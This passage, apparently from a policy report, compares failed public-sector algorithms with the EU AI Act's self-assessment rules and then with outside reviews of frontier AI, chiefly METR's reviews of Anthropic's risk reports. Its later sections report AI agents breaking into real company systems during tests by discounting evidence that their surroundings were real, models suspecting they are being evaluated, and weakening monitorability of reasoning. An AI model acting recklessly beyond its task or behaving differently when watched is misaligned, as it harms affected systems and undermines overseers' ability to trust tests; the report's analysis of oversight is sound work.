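Several of these steps would have improved on what the agencies did. The childcare service would have had to record why it chose its indicators. Dutch ministries would have been less likely to lose track of their high-risk systems, because the Act bars public authorities from using any that are not in the database. Deployers must also tell people when they are subject to such a system, and most Swedish parents did not know that they were.

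The rules on records are weaker. A provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the system's automatic logs can be deleted after six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires keeping them longer. Dutch students challenged home visits many years after they took place, by which time such logs could have been gone.

### Why an agency would assess itself

For benefits and education, Article 43 prescribes internal control, a procedure set out in Annex VI in which the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to see whether the model complies, and checks that development and monitoring match the documentation. The tax service's own staff would therefore have assessed whether its model complied with the law, using documents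 the service had written.

The Act treats biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, more strictly. If the provider has not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or if none exist, an outside organisation called a notified body must examine the system. A benefits agency assesses its own system whether or not standards exist. According to the Act's preamble, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that require a notified body.

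Under self-assessment, the provider chooses the test. The Act requires measures and thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" but does not specify a measure of fairness. The Swedish agency could therefore have relied on its own lenient fairness test. A market surveillance authority could later reject such a test as inappropriate, but only if it examined the case.

Amsterdam would probably have declared Smart Check compliant too, because the corrected model did well on old applications. The city could have tried the model on new applicants first under the Act's rules for real-world testing. Otherwise, it would have had to sign the declaration before the pilot, based on the earlier results, and would have discovered the reversed bias only through later monitoring.

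### The seven systems under the Act

| System | Would it need an assessment? | Most useful requirement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Probably | Examining data for bias | The repayment rule is outside the model |
| Robodebt | Probably not | None | Nobody has to test the averaging |
| England's exam grades | Uncertain | Accuracy testing | Ofqual could choose a lenient measure |
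| Jobseeker penalties | Probably not | None, although the oversight rule fits the fault | The law changes and the software does not |
| Dutch student grants | Uncertain | Testing for discrimination | Staff add bias when they choose from the list |
| Swedish fraud scoring | Probably | Examining data for bias | The agency passes its own fairness test |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Probably | Monitoring after launch | The bias test on old data looks good |

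The Act could help most with **proxies**. A provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and removing nationality from the inputs does not meet that duty. Article 4a, added in 2026, also lets agencies use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, provided that no other data would work and that they protect the sensitive data and later delete it. This permission already applies, so agencies can begin testing before they are required to.

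Article 4a would have been less useful to DUO. It also covers AI systems that are not high-risk, but it creates no duty to test them. If DUO's score was not AI, the article gives no permission either, and the agency would face the same uncertainty about data protection law that Dutch and Swedish agencies have described. DUO could still go through Statistics Netherlands, which returned only group totals.

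Even a thorough test of DUO's score would have missed the bias that officials added when they chose students by hand. The agency should describe this manual selection in its fundamental rights assessment, but the Act's rules on data and testing apply to the AI system itself.

The all-or-nothing repayment rule in the childcare case would have been almost entirely outside the provider's assessment. Article 9 limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving the deployer adequate technical information, and no change to the model would have altered the rule.

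The deployer's fundamental rights assessment, under Article 27, is the most likely place for the rule to be disclosed. It must describe how the agency uses the model, the specific risks of harm to the people affected, and the arrangements for complaints. An accurate assessment would have included the risk that a review could end in a demand to repay a whole year's benefit. But the service believed that the law required this, and until 2019 the highest administrative court agreed. Article 27 requires the agency to notify the authority of the results but does not require it to wait for approval, so the service could have described the rule accurately and continued to apply it.

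**Legal drift**, where the law changes but the software doesn't, would be easy to miss even if the jobseeker software counted as AI. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the system. Parliament's replacement of "must" with "may" changed only the law, so it would not have triggered a new assessment. A deployer must also update its rights assessment if it thinks any of the information there has changed, but DEWR thought nothing had.

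The requirement for human oversight might have helped indirectly. If the designers had built in a way for an official to stop a cancellation, the software would already have allowed the discretion that the law later required.

The conformity assessment does not require a system's output to comply with national benefits law. A model can therefore be well documented, free of bias and accurate by its provider's chosen measure, yet help enforce a rule that a court later rejects.

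The Act lets the provider of a self-learning model plan changes in advance, and planned changes do not count as substantial modifications. If the childcare service had documented its monthly re-estimation in 2013, it might still have been relying on the original assessment in 2018. It would have had to monitor the model and address feedback loops, in which past outputs distort future training data. That duty would have been relevant because the model was trained partly on its own selections.

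### What happens when companies decide for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it is to enforce a rule when each organisation decides whether the rule covers it. The law requires bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers initially decide whether their software does that. In the research mentioned earlier, 95 per cent of employers had no published audit. An outsider cannot tell whether these employers used no such software, decided that the law did not apply, or broke it.

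The EU's registration rule improves on this for providers who claim the exemption from high-risk status, but it does not cover those who decide earlier that their software is not AI or not on the list of high-risk uses. An agency with Robodebt's rules would probably be right to decide that. An agency with a model like the Swedish one might reach the same conclusion on weaker grounds, and nobody would automatically check.

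*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI vendors describe their own systems on a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments ask them to fill in. It draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people on the vendors' side and ten from public agencies. The answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that an agency would need to judge a product. Many vendors treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and they worried about legal exposure and competitors. The coalition of governments behind the form mostly checked whether the answers were complete, not whether they were accurate.

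The comparison with the Act is imperfect because the American form is voluntary and vendors expect the public to read it, which gives them good reasons to be vague. Under the Act, technical documentation is compulsory, goes to the authorities on request and must cover a long list of specific points. But Kuehnert and colleagues found that even the governments asking the questions struggled to interpret the answers. The researchers recommend using such documents to start a conversation and adding independent or practical tests. The Act, by contrast, lets a benefits agency start using its model on the basis of its own documents and tests.

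### The position in December 2026

No benefits agency has to carry out a conformity assessment yet, because an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original rules would have applied.

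| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, but not the main duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems in Annex III, including benefits and education |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The amendment delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months. Article 43, which describes conformity assessment, already applies because the amendment did not list its section among those delayed. But the provider's duty to carry out the assessment, the classification of systems as high-risk and the fundamental rights assessment do not apply until December 2027.

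A system already in use when the rules take effect is covered only if the provider significantly changes its design. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that launches a benefits model in January 2027 could therefore run it for about three and a half years without assessing it under the Act. Data protection and equality law would apply throughout, but they also applied to the Dutch childcare model and did not prevent that scandal.

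One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for AI in October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

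Quality management is useful, but it concerns how an organisation works. DUO obtained its quality certificate after years of discriminatory selection. The standards on data and bias will matter more for cases like DUO's.

### Does the Act demand too much or check too little?

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than real because they delayed the problem without fixing it. For public agencies, this criticism of the amendments is largely fair. The amendments simplified some paperwork, for example by letting deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, but left most of the requirements in place.

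Complying with the Act takes considerable work. A provider's quality management system must cover 13 listed aspects, and its technical documentation has nine headings. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, but a town council may not. These requirements could also encourage an agency to stay outside the Act by replacing a statistical model with a table of points written by officials. DUO's score came close to being such a table, and it was discriminatory. The agency might instead leave the selection to caseworkers, whose bias the Act does not require anyone to measure.

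Much of the paperwork would still have been useful. The Dutch benefits service, for example, ran its childcare model for years without adopting an impact assessment. These cases support basing the duties on what a system can do to people more than they support dropping the duties. Under that approach, Robodebt would have faced stricter checks than a harmless model with more complicated mathematics.

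The opposite criticism is that self-assessment checks too little. DUO's 2019 review of its own score supports this criticism. The review looked only for direct discrimination, and the same staff could have done the same under internal control.

Under the Act, a false declaration has legal consequences, and authorities can demand the documentation and logs. Since the 2026 amendment, equality and human rights bodies can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the agency where necessary. This power is available to the Swedish Equality Ombudsman but not to the journalists whom the Swedish agency refused. It helps only if an official has a reason to ask, and in most of the cases nobody outside the agencies suspected anything for years.

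Another defence of internal control is that there may not be enough qualified notified bodies to examine every benefits and education system. Article 43 therefore lets the Commission extend outside assessment to these areas later, after considering how well internal control works and how much capacity the notified bodies have.

An outside assessor would have helped in some cases. A notified body can inspect training data, demand further tests and run its own, so it could have tested the Swedish model with a different measure of fairness. But it would assess the same requirements as the agency, so it would have had no more reason than the agency to examine the childcare repayment rule. The provider may also choose its notified body, much as Human Services chose PwC. The Act removes that choice for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities put into service. If such a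 system needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out. The Commission has not extended that arrangement to benefits agencies.

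## What the cases imply for assessing advanced AI

The seven systems each did one job for one agency. A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, can do thousands of jobs, and its developer cannot list them all in advance. As of December 2026, assessment of these models depends partly on law and partly on promises by their developers.

### EU duties and American promises

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code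 calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, for instance when a company cannot find qualified ones.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these models do not go through the conformity assessment that Article 43 requires for high-risk systems. The Commission has also not yet asked the standards bodies for harmonised standards on them, so Europe has no agreed technical test that a model can pass or fail.

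Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

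### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had outside reviewers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one section of a 186-page risk report that Anthropic had released in August. The section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

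Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the eight claims of its argument in its table of contents. It claims, among other things, that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that unknown severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor edits after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

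Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

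The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, is capable enough to cause one, and gets past the safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe is then the product of three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold.

| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |
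| Reviewer's estimate | 40% | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer's estimate for a more capable model | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4% |

The developer and the reviewer agree on the risk from the first model, but the reviewer's estimate rises twentyfold if the next model is more capable. A headline that both consider the risk low would leave out this increase.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

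### Compared with the Robodebt reviews of 2017

The October review involved less access than METR's first one, a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview staff.

Access then widened again. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

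In November, METR published its first high-access assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

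| | Ombudsman, 2017 | PwC, 2017 | Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Complaints and what the departments supplied | Work inside the department | Anthropic's internal risk report | Extensive non-public data |
| Control over the text | Ombudsman | Department revised drafts | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
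| What outsiders got | A full report | Nothing at the time | The full review | Conclusions without most of the key evidence |

Like the Ombudsman, METR's October reviewers depended on an account written by the organisation under review. But METR published its doubts about Anthropic's argument, whereas the Ombudsman's published report left out his office's doubts about the law. PwC had much closer access than the October reviewers, but its role was to make Robodebt work. Access is therefore a poor measure of a review unless the reviewer is also free to challenge the premise of what is being reviewed.

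### Which patterns of failure carry over

Companies still largely decide the scope of these assessments. Anthropic wrote the claims that METR reviewed and also sets its own risk thresholds. It had revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Such revisions may be improvements, but a company that can change its own thresholds has some of the freedom the Swedish agency had when it designed its own fairness test. METR has pushed back against this limit on its reviews, objecting in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

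METR's reviews have revealed nothing like the deception of the Ombudsman. The more common problem may be that the company itself does not know the relevant facts. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken it into account when METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on that model in the spring.

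The same incidents show how averages can hide rare, severe failures. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The rate was one incident per 120 million transcripts across that total, but one per 47,000 across the first 141,000, where Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet during such a test. The second figure is far more useful because most of the 481 million transcripts offered much less opportunity for a break-in. Deloitte's error rate for the jobseeker system had a similar flaw.

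Even at the higher rate, failures would be hard to find by testing. If a failure happens once in 47,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. A tester needs about 140,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An error that rare might affect a handful of claims a year in a benefits model, but a single failure may be enough to cause serious harm if the model can attack computer systems.

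**Approvals also go out of date**, and faster than in the seven cases. METR's October review covered July's models, but METR had already published a pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September. A judgement that rests mainly on a model's limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse.

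A developer's tests cannot show what deployers will do. In a small example, Deloitte's review of the jobseeker penalties contained references invented by a language model. The harm depended on whether anybody at Deloitte looked them up, which no test of the model could have predicted. In the EU, an agency that builds a general-purpose model into a benefits system will have to assess that system separately. For catastrophic risks, though, the most important deployer may be the developer. Anthropic's report treats harm from outside customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, where new models are used before their public release.

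METR's findings have no legal force. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it. The Swedish inspectorate was in the same position in 2018, except that Anthropic had invited METR's review.

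### Where the comparison breaks down

In most of the public sector cases, people could complain and somebody eventually counted the complaints. Governments could refund money, though they could not undo all the harm to the families. Some of the harms that AI developers worry about could not be corrected even partly. A model that helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, might do most of its damage before an ombudsman could investigate. In its risk report, Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, perhaps for this reason.

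Amsterdam could risk discovering Smart Check's faults in a live pilot because the pilot was small and an official reviewed each flag. An AI developer can also begin with limited use, but it cannot run a pilot to see whether a catastrophe happens. This puts more weight on checks before use, which have a poor record in the seven cases.

The second big difference is that a model may behave differently because it suspects a test. Robodebt's division sum gave the same answer whether or not it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This does not show that the suspicion made the model behave better, but it does make good behaviour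 in the test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The same problem was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 in March (METR, 2026), and Anthropic's August report lists it among its limitations.

More realistic tests would help, but models can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for a test, which is dangerous even if they have nothing to hide. In the four break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

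AISI also reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A common way to monitor an agent is to have a second AI model read the reasoning text in which the agent plans its actions. If that text becomes less informative, auditors lose a source of evidence about why the agent acted as it did. No such evidence existed for the Dutch childcare model, and nobody could reconstruct why a particular parent had come top of the list.

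Auditors of advanced AI have some advantages over those who checked the public sector algorithms. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts, while PwC could not reproduce DUO's selection of students for home visits. Evaluators can also run a model thousands of times with small changes, without sending an inspector to anyone's home. And many of the harms from general-purpose models will be ordinary. If an agency uses a chatbot's underlying model to rank benefit claims, the people it wrongly flags can complain and researchers can count them, so the lessons of the seven cases apply without adjustment.

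### What the proposed remedies would change

The cases suggest that AI companies should not choose their own auditors. The American accord leaves the hiring to the companies. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise, independence and holding no shares in the company they evaluate. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is nevertheless too close to the industry, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

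The criticism of METR's authority is convincing. The criticism of its independence is harder to reconcile with its published reviews, in which it has repeatedly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But a safeguard should not depend on one organisation's candour, and a company that dislikes what METR says can hire another reviewer. The Commission's power to appoint experts is a better model, provided the Commission uses it.

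A government body is not necessarily independent either. The American government's testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House also negotiated the accord with the companies.

**Guaranteed access.** METR disagreed with Anthropic more sharply after its high-access work in November than after reading a document in October, but the two covered different risks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthropic granted that access voluntarily. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its supervisor away. A legal right of access would answer that objection. The Robodebt royal commission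 had the same purpose when it proposed a duty to help the Ombudsman.

**Graded levels of assurance.** Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how thoroughly they checked. AI reviews need something similar. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the text. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that spring, METR had studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with access to the companies' most capable models. A press release could truthfully call either one an independent evaluation by METR. A grade would show readers the difference, but it should also state which questions the auditor left out, since PwC's work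 on Robodebt might have earned a high grade for access despite its omissions.

**Reassessment after changes.** In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risk than judging one model at its public release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise notes that risks now emerge during development. But assessments on a fixed schedule would still have taken months to catch a change like the one in Australia's jobseeker law. Companies would also need to reopen an assessment when a model gains a new ability, when staff give it access to new systems, or when they discover that a safeguard has failed.

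**Incident reporting** is the remedy with the best evidence behind it. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in because they were preparing records for an outsider, and publication let other developers look for the same misconfiguration. But a duty to report covers only what a company has noticed, so it is useful only if the company must also search for incidents and an outsider can ask how thorough the search was.

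The Commission now has **the power to halt use** of an AI system, while METR and the auditors under the American accord do not. Some companies had promised to stop on their own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports criticism from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. That is also a good reason to give the power to an outside body that can apply it to every company.

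### The case against heavy assessment

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A tribunal could check a Robodebt demand against payslips, but an auditor of misalignment has no comparable records. In November, METR and Anthropic's researchers were both still very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

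A compulsory audit under these conditions could write a weak measure into law. Companies would then optimise for it, and a certificate would give the public confidence the evidence does not justify. AISI is more cautious. It says it is not seeking to impose requirements, and wants to work with the industry to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

Assessment can also do harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations before resuming most of them. Every additional evaluator with deep access is another place from which dangerous knowledge or trade secrets could leak. Heavy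 requirements also take up the time of the few people who understand these models, some of whom would otherwise be fixing the faults.

These are strong arguments against a pass-or-fail certificate and against copying the EU's paperwork for high-risk systems. They are much weaker arguments against letting outsiders see the evidence. Cotra herself concludes that companies should publish more of it so that researchers can develop standards. The lack of a settled method also doesn't excuse a company from reporting a break-in or from telling readers that its reviewer saw only a document. If Ofqual had published its exam formula and tests a month before results day, statisticians could have noticed, without an agreed standard of fairness, that the back-test assumed perfect rankings.
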